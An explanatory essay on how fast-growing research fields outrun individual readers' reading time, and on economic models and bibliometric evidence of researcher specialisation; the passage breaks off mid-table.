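# How growing research fields outrun their readers, and how researchers specialise in response

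## What happens to a reader when a field grows faster than reading time?

Researchers keep up with their field largely by reading each other's publications. While a field is small, one person can read all of them. If it keeps growing, more is eventually published each year than one person can read, and everyone in the field then has to skip papers, learn a narrower area, share the work with colleagues or rely on summaries. Historians, economists and information scientists have all studied how this happens, and scholars were complaining about it before scientific journals existed.

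A *field* is a body of researchers and publications that address a shared set of problems and cite one another. It can be much smaller than a university department. Superconductivity is a field, for example, and physics contains many fields. *Coverage* is the share of a field's new publications that one person reads in a year, so someone who reads 50 out of 200 has 25% coverage. *Specialisation* is the concentration of a researcher's learning or output in a narrow part of a field. A reader with low coverage has not necessarily specialised. Someone with 16% coverage might read papers at random, the most famous papers, or everything on one narrow topic and nothing else, and only the last of these is specialisation.

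The *burden of knowledge* is the amount a newcomer must learn before being able to add something new. In *The Burden of Knowledge*, Prusak describes a friend who took a doctorate in organic chemistry thirty-five years earlier, when examiners expected a fair grasp of the whole subject. The friend thinks attempting that now would be foolish. The economist Benjamin Jones has modelled how researchers respond to this burden. *Crowding*, by contrast, occurs when many researchers work on the same problems and compete for the same results, posts and attention. It can happen even in a field that takes only a month to learn.

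### Three kinds of growth

A field's growth can mean more papers a year, more active researchers, or more for a newcomer to learn before starting. Because these often rise together, people can be too quick to infer the number of researchers or the difficulty of starting from a count of papers.

The number of papers in a field can be a poor guide to how many people work in it or how much there is to learn. Researchers who split one result into four short papers raise the count without adding people or knowledge. Those who work in secret, as many did during the Second World War, add both but publish hardly any papers. A good textbook can also reduce the amount to learn even as papers accumulate. In *Society's Needs in Scientific and Technical Information*, a 1974 lecture, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described how textbooks, handbooks and graduate teaching had absorbed the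 older literature, so that a student could skip most of it and start close to the research front. Price thought this process had begun to fail, because scientists had found faster ways to share new results that did little to turn them into a settled body of knowledge.

For science as a whole, the growth in papers seems to come mostly from growth in the number of scientists. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, rely on a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998. Papers per scientist rose over the century, but so did the number of co-authors. After Fanelli and Larivière adjusted for co-authorship, output per scientist had not risen overall and had probably slipped in most disciplines. A rising paper count is therefore decent evidence that the number of scientists is rising, but much weaker evidence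 about the burden of knowledge, which publication totals don't measure.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Take a reader who can manage 250 papers a year, in a field that publishes 200 now and doubles its output every three years. If a field publishes $N_0$ papers in its first year and doubles every $d$ years, its yearly output after $t$ years is

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

and the coverage of someone who reads $R$ papers a year is

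$$C(t) = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{N(t)}\right)$$

At first the reader can read 250 papers and only 200 are published, but this spare time runs out in just under a year. After three years the reader can cover 250 of 400 papers, or 62.5%, and that share then halves every three years. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to read every paper at half an hour each.

| Years from start | Papers that year | Coverage | Hours to read everything |
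|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 62.5% | 200 |
| 6 | 800 | 31% | 400 |
| 9 | 1,600 | 16% | 800 |
| 12 | 3,200 | 8% | 1,600 |

By year twelve, reading everything is most of a full-time job.

Reading faster only delays the drop in coverage. Coverage first falls below 100% after $d \log_2(R/N_0)$ years, so doubling reading speed postpones the drop by the field's doubling time, which here is three years. Reading ten times as fast would postpone it by about ten years.

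Now suppose the reader would rather cover one part of the field completely. A subfield with a share $s$ of the field publishes $sN(t)$ papers, and the reader can cover all of it as long as

$$s \le \frac{R}{N(t)}$$

The largest subfield that the reader can cover is 62.5% of the field after three years, 16% after nine and 8% after twelve, a fall of about 21% a year. Choosing a speciality once is not enough, because a subfield that keeps its share of the field grows as fast as the field does. A reader who settles in year nine on a subfield with 16% of the papers can cover only half of it by year twelve. To avoid having to narrow again, the reader can pick a subfield that grows more slowly than its neighbours or accept partial coverage of a larger one.

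### How fast science has grown

Three years is a very short doubling time. A small, young field may grow that fast for a while. AI safety, whose yearly output a few people once surveyed by themselves, has grown quickly, but science as a whole grows far more slowly.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, wrote that both the literature and the number of scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years, at a remarkably regular pace, since Newton's day. Over nearly 300 years, this had multiplied science by a little less than a million. He explained the growth by reasoning that the average paper attracted about one new citation a year and each new paper cited about twelve others. Every twelve existing papers therefore gave rise to one more each year, a growth rate of roughly 8%.

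Price's best-known counts were of journals. *Science Since Babylon* (1961), as summarised in Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), reports that the number doubled every fifteen years and rose tenfold every half-century. Journals are a crude unit because thick and thin ones count the same. Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* also points out that the book's graph counts every journal founded by a given date, including those that had since folded. The graph therefore overstates how many titles a reader faced at any one time. But Price had already counted papers in a single field in 1951, and found steady exponential growth there too, from about 1760 to 1880.

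Bornmann and colleagues had much better data. They took yearly publication totals from four large databases (Dimensions, Microsoft Academic, Scopus and Web of Science), the longest series running from 1670 to 2018, added the totals up year by year, and fitted growth curves to all four series at once. A single curve gives growth of 4.10% a year. The doubling time follows from the growth rate $g$:

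$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

which for 4.10% comes to 17.3 years. A single curve fits badly, though. Growth ran at 2.87% a year until the early nineteenth century, 5.62% during the Industrial Revolution, 3.78% from 1881 to 1952, and 5.08% since then, which means a doubling every 14 years. Price's range was about right for his own time and too fast for the early centuries, and science has been a good deal less regular than he believed.

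Bornmann and colleagues had to estimate much of the pre-1900 data behind these totals, and they concede that more publications need not mean more usable knowledge. Their curves also track the total number of publications to date, whereas how much of a field a reader can cover depends on the number published each year. These two numbers grow at the same rate when growth is steady, and at roughly the same rate otherwise.

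With a 14-year doubling time, the imaginary reader falls behind much more slowly. Three doublings take 42 years, so coverage falls to 16% at about the end of a career. A physicist of the 1970s could lose touch with most of a field so gradually that they would hardly notice.

Price expected the growth to stop by itself, at least in the richest countries. He thought that their growth had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950 and would virtually break down within 30 to 45 years, while developing countries kept the world total on course. The world total has stayed on course, with no sign of levelling off in the data up to 2018. In Britain, the one country that Bornmann and colleagues examined separately, growth slowed after 1983 but did not break down, falling only from 8.65% to 6.42% a year.

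A better objection to the arithmetic is that it treats all papers as equally worth reading. Price estimated that if the world had 30,000 journals, a well-chosen 175 would contain half of the papers and probably 70 to 80% of the important content. A reader with 16% coverage who chooses well might therefore miss little important work. But important work also grows. According to The New York Review of Books' account of Price's work, science doubles every ten or fifteen years and very good science every twenty. Reading selectively delays the problem, and it requires some way of telling which papers are good before reading them.

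### How much researchers read

The figure of 250 papers a year is close to what American academics report. Donald King began surveying scholars about their reading habits in 1977, and he and Carol Tenopir, an information scientist at the University of Tennessee, later repeated the survey at intervals. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) reports the 2012 round. Librarians at five US universities e-mailed the survey to some 11,000 faculty, and 877 answered, a response rate of under 8% if every invitation arrived. The survey asked how many scholarly articles each person had read in the past 30 days, counting only those read past the abstract.

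Respondents to the 2012 survey read a mean of about 21 articles a month, or 252 a year, but the median was 15 a month. Earlier rounds left out the humanities. Without them, the mean was 150 articles a year in 1977, 188 in 1993, 281 in 2005 and 264 in 2012.

The number of articles academics read each year rose by almost nine-tenths between 1977 and 2005, then stopped rising. *Changes in scholarly reading* (2019) attributes the increase mainly to online journals, which made articles quicker to find. But the time spent on each article also fell, from 48 minutes in 1977 to about 31 in both 2005 and 2012. Multiplying articles by minutes gives roughly 120 hours of reading a year in 1977, 145 in 2005 and 135 in 2012, so academics were reading far more articles in only slightly more time. Tenopir and colleagues suspect that a productive reading can't get much shorter than half an hour. Tenopir also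 guessed, in a comment repeated in The Scientist's *Researchers Read Fewer Papers*, that people probably had no more time to give to reading.

The drop from 281 to 264 is weak evidence of a decline. Each round asked different people at a different mix of universities, respondents estimated from memory, and their answers varied enormously. Tenopir and colleagues put more weight on the trend than on any single number, and they report only the first signs of a plateau. The earlier rise is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

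Academics' reading almost doubled between 1977 and 2005, but at the post-war rate that Bornmann and colleagues found, the scientific literature quadrupled. A respondent with average habits, in a field that grew as fast as science as a whole, would have lost about half of their coverage.

The true figures are probably worse. The survey also asked about the last article each person had read, and only 55% of those articles were less than two years old. At that rate, about 140 of the 252 articles would be recent, and they would be spread across every field the person follows. About a fifth of the readings were for teaching. Other publications also take up reading time. *Scholarly Reading and the Value of Academic Library Collections* (Tenopir, Volentine and King, 2012) reports that respondents at six British universities averaged 22 articles a month, plus seven books and ten other publications.

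Almost three-quarters of the American respondents, however, already knew of the information in the last article they read, from a citation, a colleague, a conference or an e-mail. A researcher who reads only a small share of a field's papers may therefore still have heard about most of what matters.

### An old complaint, and Price's invisible colleges

In 1621 the Oxford scholar Robert Burton complained of a "vast Chaos and confusion of Bookes". Leibniz wrote of a horrible and ever-growing heap of books, and the French librarian Adrien Baillet feared that their number would bring back barbarism. Engelsberg Ideas' *The polymath in the age of specialisation* places these complaints in the first of three crises of knowledge, with the second in the nineteenth century and the third in the present. Knowledge was growing along with the number of books. The ancient physician Dioscorides had described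 500 species of plants; Caspar Bauhin described 6,000 in 1623, and John Ray 18,000 in 1682. According to the essay, more specialisation followed each crisis. During the nineteenth-century crisis, Auguste Comte coined the word "specialisation" in French and John Stuart Mill brought it into English.

Four centuries of complaint could mean that the problem is permanent and serious, or that every generation feels swamped and science gets on perfectly well. Eugene Garfield, a founder of the statistical study of publications, took the second view in *In Truth, The `Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth*. He granted that the literature was growing and that researchers had to be selective, with the help of computer searches, but he thought the talk of drowning was baseless and made conscientious people anxious. Price was nearly as calm in 1974. He remarked that 90% of all the scientists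 who had ever lived were alive then, and that this had been true since the 1660s. Steady doubling guarantees this. If the number of scientists doubles every 12 years, the latest 40 years account for nine-tenths of all scientists so far. Science had coped before by splitting natural philosophy into disciplines and by founding journals that printed only abstracts.

This history is reassuring about science but much less so about the individual reader, because the remedies Price lists kept science going by letting each person ignore more of it.

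Price also noticed a remedy that nobody had planned. Citation patterns showed that recent papers formed clusters, with many links within each cluster and few between them. Each cluster seemed to be the work of about 100 authors, within a factor of two. He called such a group an *invisible college*. Its members might work on different continents, but they knew one another and shared drafts long before publication. In a passage quoted in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, Price held that these groups solved a crisis of communication by "reducing a large group to a small select one", no bigger than personal relationships could handle. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, the sociologist Diana Crane looked back on her 1972 book about invisible colleges and judged that most later studies had supported its ideas.

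The size of these groups roughly fits the reading surveys. A hundred authors who each publish two or three papers a year produce 200 to 300 papers, about as many as one person reads. The match may be a coincidence, and co-authorship would lower the total. But if personal contact and reading time both limit the size of a college, it cannot double whenever its field does and has to split. Price suspected that this had happened many times, and suggested that organic chemistry and metallurgy might each have formed when a single cluster broke up.

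## Why would more knowledge lead researchers to specialise?

Researchers who can't keep up with a whole field could go on reading a little of everything, or study for longer before starting work. An explanation of specialisation has to show why they would choose a narrower area instead. Benjamin Jones argues that breadth takes too much learning as knowledge builds up. Other economists think that people narrow because concentrating on one thing brings greater returns. Researchers may also simply be trying to get away from competitors.

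### What an innovator chooses

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, imagines a person who chooses a career at birth. They can earn a wage straight away, or pay for an education and become an innovator, who earns royalties from new ideas. An innovator has to pick an area, such as aircraft or drugs, and decide how much of the knowledge behind it to learn. For aircraft, that knowledge includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science.

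Jones draws the knowledge behind each area as a circle. A person's *breadth*, $b$, is the fraction of the circle that they learn. The *depth*, $D$, is how much there is to learn in the whole circle, so the person learns an amount $bD$. Education then costs

$$E = (bD)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a positive number. Learning a quarter of one circle costs as much as learning half of another that is half as deep.

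Breadth is worth paying for because someone who knows more facts and methods can combine them in more ways. Leaving aside the general state of technology, Jones assumes that an innovator's ideas arrive at a rate proportional to

$$A \, b^{\beta} L^{-\sigma}$$

Here $A$ measures how promising the area is, and $L$ is the number of innovators with the same speciality. The exponents $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are positive, so innovators have more ideas when their knowledge is broader and fewer when their speciality is crowded, because people in the same speciality partly duplicate each other's work.

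Each innovator broadens their knowledge until learning more would cost more than it would earn. At that point, they spend a fixed fraction of their lifetime income on education, $\beta/(\varepsilon-\beta)$, whatever their area and whenever they were born. Greater depth therefore works like a higher price for breadth. If depth doubles and income stays the same, an innovator spends the same amount on education but gets half the breadth.

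Jones assumes that carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle, so specialists have to work in teams. An innovator who knows a quarter of the circle needs three colleagues who know the rest. In general, the smallest possible team has $1/b$ members, rounded up. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who did.

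### When each topic takes twice as long to learn

Suppose a project draws on 12 topics and each takes six months to learn. People study for three years, so each person learns six topics and they work in pairs to cover all 12. Then the amount to learn in each topic doubles, so each takes a year.

| | Years of study | Topics learned | Team needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| After, if people study twice as long | 6 | 6 | 2 |
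| After, if they cover half as many topics | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After, if they do some of each | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Before the change, the members of a team had studied for six years between them. Afterwards they need 12 years in total however they respond, because each of the 12 topics takes a year to learn. They can divide those years up by each studying for longer, which leaves less time for having ideas, or by forming larger teams, which takes people away from other work.

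In Jones's model, the choice between these responses depends on income. If the cost of education is proportional to the years of study ($\varepsilon = 1$), people will still study for three years if their lifetime income hasn't changed. They will study for four years if it has risen by a third, and for six if it has doubled. More knowledge leads to specialisation only when it outruns what people can afford to learn. (Jones counts education as an expense and not in years, but a version of the model that includes the years makes the same predictions.)

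### The six predictions

Jones (2005), in a working paper with the same title, derives six predictions from this reasoning.

| | Over time | Between areas at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Rises | The same everywhere |
| Specialisation | Rises if depth grows fast enough | Greater in deeper areas |
| Team size | Rises if depth grows fast enough | Larger in deeper areas |

The surprising prediction is that people in every area should get the same amount of education, rather than studying for longer in deeper areas. If innovators in one area earned more than those in another, newcomers would enter it until crowding brought incomes back down. Once incomes are equal, and education costs a fixed fraction of income, people in every area buy the same amount of education, but those in deeper areas gain less breadth from it. Deeper areas also attract fewer people. If $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are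 equal, an area that is twice as deep as another, and equally promising, attracts half as many innovators.

Over time, incomes rise and people buy more education. Jones assumes that depth grows in proportion to $X^{\delta}$, where $X$ is the productivity of the economy. Breadth then shrinks from one generation to the next only if

$$\delta > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

or, in the example above, only if depth grows faster than income. Education would get longer even if depth didn't grow at all, because Jones attributes the rise to the growing rewards for learning. Longer doctorates are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a growing burden.

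Innovators who specialise more narrowly also have fewer ideas each, so a growing burden of knowledge tends to slow economic growth unless more people go into research or ideas become easier to find. But Jones suggests that a scientific revolution or better teaching might reduce the amount to learn, and the model implies that people would then specialise less. Price made a similar point about textbooks.

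Some of these results depend heavily on Jones's choice of mathematics. Education costs a fixed fraction of income because of the curves he chose for its costs and benefits. With different curves, people might respond to greater depth by studying for longer, or by studying less. The prediction that education is the same everywhere also depends on people moving freely into better-paid areas, which is easier for someone choosing a career at birth than for a 45-year-old chemist.

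Jones found that the six predictions fitted US patent records, but those records may not be an independent test of the model, because they may also have inspired it. The 2005 paper presents the model first and the records second, while the later version starts with the records and offers the model as an explanation of them.

### Specialising because it pays

Jones's model leaves out the difficulty of coordinating a team, which Becker and Murphy (1992) treat as the main limit on specialisation in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. Their model covers workers of every kind. A team must complete a range of tasks to produce anything, and its $n$ members divide the tasks equally, so each person has a narrower job in a larger team. People get better at a task when they do less of everything else, but they also have to communicate, trust each other and stop each other from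 shirking, which all becomes harder as the team grows.

Becker and Murphy illustrate this with an equation for net output per member, which in slightly simplified form is

$$y = K n^{\theta} - c \, n^{\kappa}$$

where $K$ rises with the general knowledge available, $c$ sets the cost of coordination, and $\kappa$ is greater than $\theta$. The best team size is

$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{\theta K}{\kappa c}\right)^{1/(\kappa-\theta)}$$

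Suppose $K = 12$, $c = 1$, $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\kappa = \tfrac{3}{2}$. Someone working alone produces 11 units. In a team of four, each member produces 16, the maximum for any team size. In a team of nine, coordination uses up so much output that each member produces only 9. If either $K$ doubles or $c$ halves, with the other unchanged, the best team has eight members and each person's range of tasks halves.

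More knowledge also leads people to specialise in Becker and Murphy's model, but they do it to produce more, whereas Jones's innovators would like to be broader but can't learn enough. In Becker and Murphy's model, general knowledge makes it more rewarding to practise a particular skill. A surgeon who operates every day is better at it than a doctor who operates occasionally, and has more reason to keep learning about surgery.

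The effort of coordinating with other specialists can also explain why people stop narrowing their field. A historian who studied only a few years of the past would know them extremely well, but would constantly need to consult the historians of the years before and after. It is easier for one person to study a longer, more self-contained period. Most paediatricians treat many diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would otherwise have to visit several doctors to find out. Some do specialise in childhood cancers or liver diseases, which take much more knowledge to detect and treat.

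Medicine also suggests that the burden of knowledge doesn't fully explain specialisation. Becker and Murphy estimate that at most 15% of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the late twentieth century. Jones's model could explain that rise, but Becker and Murphy add that American physicians were much more specialised than those in Canada and western Europe, who presumably had much the same medical knowledge to learn.

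Adam Smith's older explanation was that the size of the market limits specialisation. A village can't support a liver specialist, but a city can. In research, this would mean that people specialise when a field has enough members to support a narrow journal or conference, even if the field has become no harder to learn. Becker and Murphy reply that cities contain many specialists with nearly identical skills, who could have divided the work more finely if market size were the only limit. This argument is good for large fields but weaker for small ones, where a narrow topic may have only three people who care about it. Becker and Murphy accept that market size limits specialists in small towns.

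Economists also disagree about whether easier communication increases specialisation. In Becker and Murphy's model it does, because it helps specialists work together. In *The Demand for Coordination*, a later model of how organisations divide tasks, it often has the opposite effect. People who communicate a lot in that model are better off with broad jobs and the freedom to adjust what they do, so easier communication can make their jobs broader.

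### When individuals specialise too much for the group

*Specialists and Generalists* (Anderson, 2011) shows how specialisation can be sensible for each researcher but bad for the group. In its model, a specialist learns skills from one discipline and a *generalist* learns them from two. Entering a second discipline takes a fixed amount of time, enough to learn $c$ skills, because a newcomer has to master its jargon and literature and get to know people in it. A specialist can therefore learn $K$ skills, while a generalist has time for only $K - c$. Each skill has the same chance $\pi$ of failing on any given problem, and a researcher solves the problem if at least one skill works.

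If everyone can work on every problem, nobody should be a generalist, because a specialist solves a problem with probability $1-\pi^{K}$ and a generalist with probability only $1-\pi^{K-c}$. Generalists have an advantage only when barriers between disciplines keep specialists from working on the other discipline's problems, because they can't get funding for them, can't follow the jargon or never hear about them. With these barriers, if a fraction $\phi$ of problems belongs to the larger discipline, its specialists solve only $\phi(1-\pi^{K})$ of all problems.

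Suppose specialists learn three skills and generalists learn two, and 80% of problems belong to the larger discipline. The table shows the chance of solving a problem for one person and for a group of ten who all make the same choice.

| Chance that a skill works | One specialist | One generalist | Ten specialists | Ten generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 75% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 22% | 19% | 77% | 88% |

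When problems are easy, a person does better as a generalist. When they are hard, the third skill matters more than the extra problems, so everyone specialises. But ten people with the same specialism have skills to spare on the problems they can reach, and none of them can touch the remaining 20%. The group would do better if they had all been generalists. In Anderson's model, individuals specialise when the group needs generalists if

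$$\frac{1-\pi^{K-c}}{1-\pi^{K}} < \phi < \frac{1-\pi^{N(K-c)}}{1-\pi^{NK}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people. With ten people and hard problems, this covers any $\phi$ between about 70% and 92%. (The same applies in reverse if the other discipline is the larger one.) The range widens as problems get harder and as more people join.

This comparison understates how well specialists could do, because all ten chose the same discipline. They did so because Anderson's researchers want to solve the problem themselves and don't mind if somebody else solves it too. If seven had chosen the larger discipline and three the smaller one, the group would have solved about 83% of the hard problems. More than half of the loss therefore comes from crowding into one discipline rather than from specialisation itself. Jones's innovators, who earn less in a crowded speciality, would have had a reason to spread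 out.

Anderson also leaves out collaboration, which matters most for problems with several parts. A study of nerve conduction, for example, might need biology for one part and physics for another. In an extended version of the model, where one person has to solve both parts, being a generalist can be the better choice even without barriers. But a biologist and a physicist could work together instead. Anderson suspects that collaboration would make generalists more valuable, since they could connect specialists from different fields, but doesn't claim that real research has too few generalists.

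In the model, removing the barriers between disciplines to encourage generalists can have the opposite effect. Without barriers, specialists can work on everything, so generalists lose their only advantage, at least on problems that don't need both disciplines.

### Escaping competitors

Researchers may also specialise simply to avoid competing with others who are working on the same thing. Imagine ten mathematicians who have each read everything in their small field. If they all attack the same famous problem, nine will probably be beaten to it. Each could instead choose a minor problem and have it to themselves. Their published work would become narrower, even though they had no trouble keeping up with the field.

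Jones's model also includes crowding, but there it affects which areas researchers choose, not how narrowly they specialise. They spread evenly around the circle of knowledge, and each still learns as much of it as they can manage. I find this reasonable, because researchers can avoid rivals without narrowing. They could move to an equally broad area with fewer people in it, or combine two fields that few others know. Competition is therefore a better explanation for why researchers change areas than for why they specialise.

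Borjas and Doran (2012), in *Cognitive Mobility*, study how researchers move from one set of questions to another after a change in supply or demand. Their example is the arrival of many Soviet mathematicians in the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Telling the explanations apart

Papers on narrower topics would fit all of these explanations. The explanations differ more in what they predict when only one factor changes.

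| What changes | Burden of knowledge | Coordination costs | Skill choice | Escape from competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More to learn about each topic | Narrower people, larger teams | Narrower only if the new knowledge makes specialists more productive | Narrower if a second discipline becomes harder to enter | No change |
| Cheaper coordination | No change | Narrower people, larger teams | No change | No change |
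| Harder problems, with no more to learn | No change | Not modelled | Narrower | No change |
| More researchers, with no more to learn | People spread out but stay as broad | No change in a large field | No change, but the group loses more | Narrower, or a move elsewhere |

Jones argues that people who study for longer should become broader unless there is more to learn. But in Becker and Murphy's model, too, people acquire more knowledge over time while their jobs become narrower, so longer education doesn't settle the matter in Jones's favour. Comparing areas at one time is a better test. Jones expects innovators in shallow and deep areas to have equal amounts of education, whereas Becker and Murphy expect sectors with more educated people to be more specialised.

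The Soviet collapse exposed Western mathematicians to both unfamiliar ideas and new rivals, so it can help test whether knowledge or competition leads researchers to specialise. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) found that teams grew most in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, including in countries outside the United States. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, a working paper on the same episode, reports that mathematicians in those subfields also became more specialised. A desire to avoid competitors could explain the specialisation, but it doesn't obviously explain the larger teams. Jones's model explains both, and so does Becker and Murphy's if the Soviet ideas made specialists more productive.

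## Do researchers in fact become more specialised as fields grow?

Most of the evidence suggests that researchers have become more specialised as science has grown, although the size of the change depends on the measure used. Nobody can directly observe how broad a researcher's knowledge is, so studies infer it from publications and patents. Some count the fields a person has worked in, while others measure the share of a person's papers in one field or how often the person moves between subjects. A career that looks broad on one of these measures can look narrow on another.

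It is also easier to find a trend than its cause. While science was growing, communication became cheaper, equipment became more expensive, and scientists began to list helpers as authors instead of thanking them in a footnote. Any of these changes might have affected how people divide up research. The collapse of the Soviet Union offers the best chance of separating the effect of growth from theirs, because it gave mathematicians much more to learn in some subfields than in others.

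### Inventors and their patents

Jones used the 2.1 million patents that the United States issued between 1975 and 1999. He measured specialisation by checking whether an inventor's consecutive patents fell into the same one of 414 technological classes. A person with narrow knowledge should find it harder to change class. This doesn't work for teams, because a battery expert can help design a telephone one year and a car the next without learning anything about either. So Jones counted only people who had invented alone.

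From 1975 to 1993, the probability that a solo inventor changed class fell by about three percentage points a decade, or 6% of its level. It fell in 34 of 36 broad categories of technology, but the fall was statistically significant in only 20. At 6% a decade, the probability would take more than a century to halve.

Teams grew faster, from an average of 1.73 inventors per patent to 2.33, and grew in all 36 categories. Jones also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by looking up their names and zip codes on a public website. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. He reads this as a sign of longer education, since the gaps between an inventor's later patents did not lengthen. The inventors he could match were not a random sample, but adjusting for the differences he could observe changed the result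 little.

The trend among solo inventors may be biased by a change in who works alone, because solo inventors became rarer. If inventors with wide interests increasingly joined teams, those still working alone would look more specialised even if no individual had changed. The bias could equally run the other way, because Jones's theory implies that the most specialised inventors need colleagues most. Those who still work alone should then be unusually broad, and the true rise in specialisation would be larger than 6%.

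Jones's comparison of different technologies at the same date is more persuasive, because cheaper telephone calls should have affected all of them. In 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology, inventors first patented at an average age of 29. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, Jones counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back to 1975. Patents with more knowledge behind them came from larger teams, and solo inventors who held such patents were less likely to move to another patent class. Yet an increase of one standard deviation in the amount of knowledge went with at most an extra tenth of a year in the inventors' age at first patent.

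This is the odd combination that Jones's model predicts. The weak point in the evidence is the count of earlier patents, which may partly reflect how crowded an industry is with patents. If firms patent every small change to a product, a new patent will follow thousands of others, even if a newcomer could learn everything about the industry in a month.

### The falling share of generalists

Patents reveal little about people who never invent anything, including most academics. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues studied 2.78 million scientists with at least three papers each. They sorted journal articles from 1960 to 2020 into 292 fields, such as organic chemistry and discrete mathematics, and calculated what share of each scientist's first-author papers fell in that scientist's most frequent field. They called scientists specialists if this share was at least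 half, and generalists otherwise.

The share of generalists fell from 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. In another version of the paper, Risha and colleagues (2023) analysed 2.30 million scientists and found a fall from 55% to 40%. Both versions use the same fields and cut-off, so the difference presumably comes from which scientists they included. The size of the fall (13 or 15 percentage points) seems more reliable than any estimate of the share itself.

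Part of the fall may be due to the growth of teams rather than to any narrowing of researchers' interests. In many laboratory sciences, the junior researcher who did most of the work is listed as first author and the head of the laboratory is listed last. A chemist who worked alone in the 1960s would have been first author throughout a long career. A modern chemist with equally wide interests might be first author only as a student and for a few years afterwards, probably on one subject, and so would look like a specialist.

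The list of fields is also a problem because it is modern. Someone who worked on a single new subject in 1965 may be counted as a generalist if that subject has since divided into several fields, so the real increase in specialisation might be smaller than 13 points. It might also be larger, because a fixed list can't be used to detect people narrowing within a field. Prusak's friend had to know the whole of organic chemistry, whereas someone who publishes only in organic chemistry now may know a small part of it, and both would score 1.

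### Do people narrow, or do narrower people replace them?

The share of specialists can rise even if no individual researcher becomes more specialised. Risha and colleagues recalculated the score of each of about 455,000 scientists with longer publication records over a moving window of ten papers, and 77% stayed on the same side of the 0.5 line throughout (82% in the 2023 version). They conclude that being a generalist is a fairly stable personal trait, not a strategy that people adopt for part of a career. If they are right, most of the decline in generalists must come from changes in who enters science and who stays in it.

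The 77% doesn't prove this, because the other 23% are more than enough to account for the whole decline. Imagine 100 scientists, of whom 49 are generalists. If 18 generalists become specialists and five specialists become generalists, only 36 generalists remain, even though 77 people stayed in the same category. Scientists can also narrow their work without changing category. Someone who goes from publishing 55% of their papers in one field to 95% counts as a specialist throughout. And people might stay in one category because switching is hard, in which case staying would be a poor measure of personality.

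Comparing generations gives better evidence. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, have since replaced the 0.5 cut-off with a measure of how quickly a scientist moves into new fields. They assume that the number of fields $F$ in which someone has published grows with their number of papers $N$ according to

$$F \propto N^{\beta}$$

and estimate $\beta$ separately for each person. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a $\beta$ of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has one of 0.23. If both had started with one field in their first paper and followed the formula exactly, Simon would have reached about 28 fields by his hundredth paper and Abbiendi about three. The advantage of this measure is that it shouldn't rise simply because someone has a long career, as a plain count of fields does.

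Lin and colleagues grouped scientists by the year in which they started publishing, from 1900 to 2020. The share with a $\beta$ in the top quarter fell in all ten disciplines they examined, and it fell more in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. Later generations have explored fewer fields for a given number of papers. This supports the idea that narrower scientists are replacing broader ones, although later generations might have started out equally broad and narrowed sooner.

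Newcomers may be narrower because of who trains them. Lin and colleagues found that, among about 88,000 scientists whose advisers are on record, people tended to have a $\beta$ similar to their adviser's. They think advisers pass on a style of research, so specialists train more specialists. But students also choose their advisers, and someone who wants to work on one protein for ten years will probably apply to a laboratory that does that.

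Generalists may also be more likely to leave. Lin and colleagues found that they publish substantially fewer papers a year than specialists at every career stage, which is a disadvantage when hiring committees count papers. More researchers now leave early, too. Milojević and colleagues studied three disciplines and found that the time for half of researchers to leave the field fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five in the 2010s (summarised in RealKM, 2020).

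When most people leave, a modest difference in who stays can greatly change the mix of researchers who remain. If equal numbers of specialists and generalists start out, and 30% of the specialists but only 17% of the generalists stay, generalists make up 36% of those who remain. None of these studies can distinguish a generalist who never entered science from one who gave up after two papers, because both are missing from the data.

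### Switching between topics more often

Physicists seem at first to be an exception. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. For each physicist, Zeng and colleagues linked any two papers that shared a reference. The papers formed clusters, with many links inside each and few between them, and Zeng and colleagues counted every cluster of at least three papers as a topic. A typical physicist had about four topics.

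The number of topics per career hardly changed between generations, but physicists became more likely to switch topic from one paper to the next. Earlier physicists tended to finish with one topic before starting another, while later ones worked on several at once. To check whether switching rose only because physicists were publishing more papers, Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of each physicist's papers and measured switching again. It did not rise over time in the shuffled careers, so the trend must come from the order in which physicists worked on their topics. The trend remained when they left out papers to which the physicist had probably contributed little. They found similar patterns among computer scientists.

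This is compatible with the decline of generalists, because switching is different from breadth. The table shows three imaginary scientists who have each written 12 papers.

| The 12 papers | Share in largest field | Switches between papers |
|---|---|---|
| Six on one topic in organic chemistry, then six on another | 100% | 1 out of 11 |
| The same two topics, taken alternately | 100% | 11 out of 11 |
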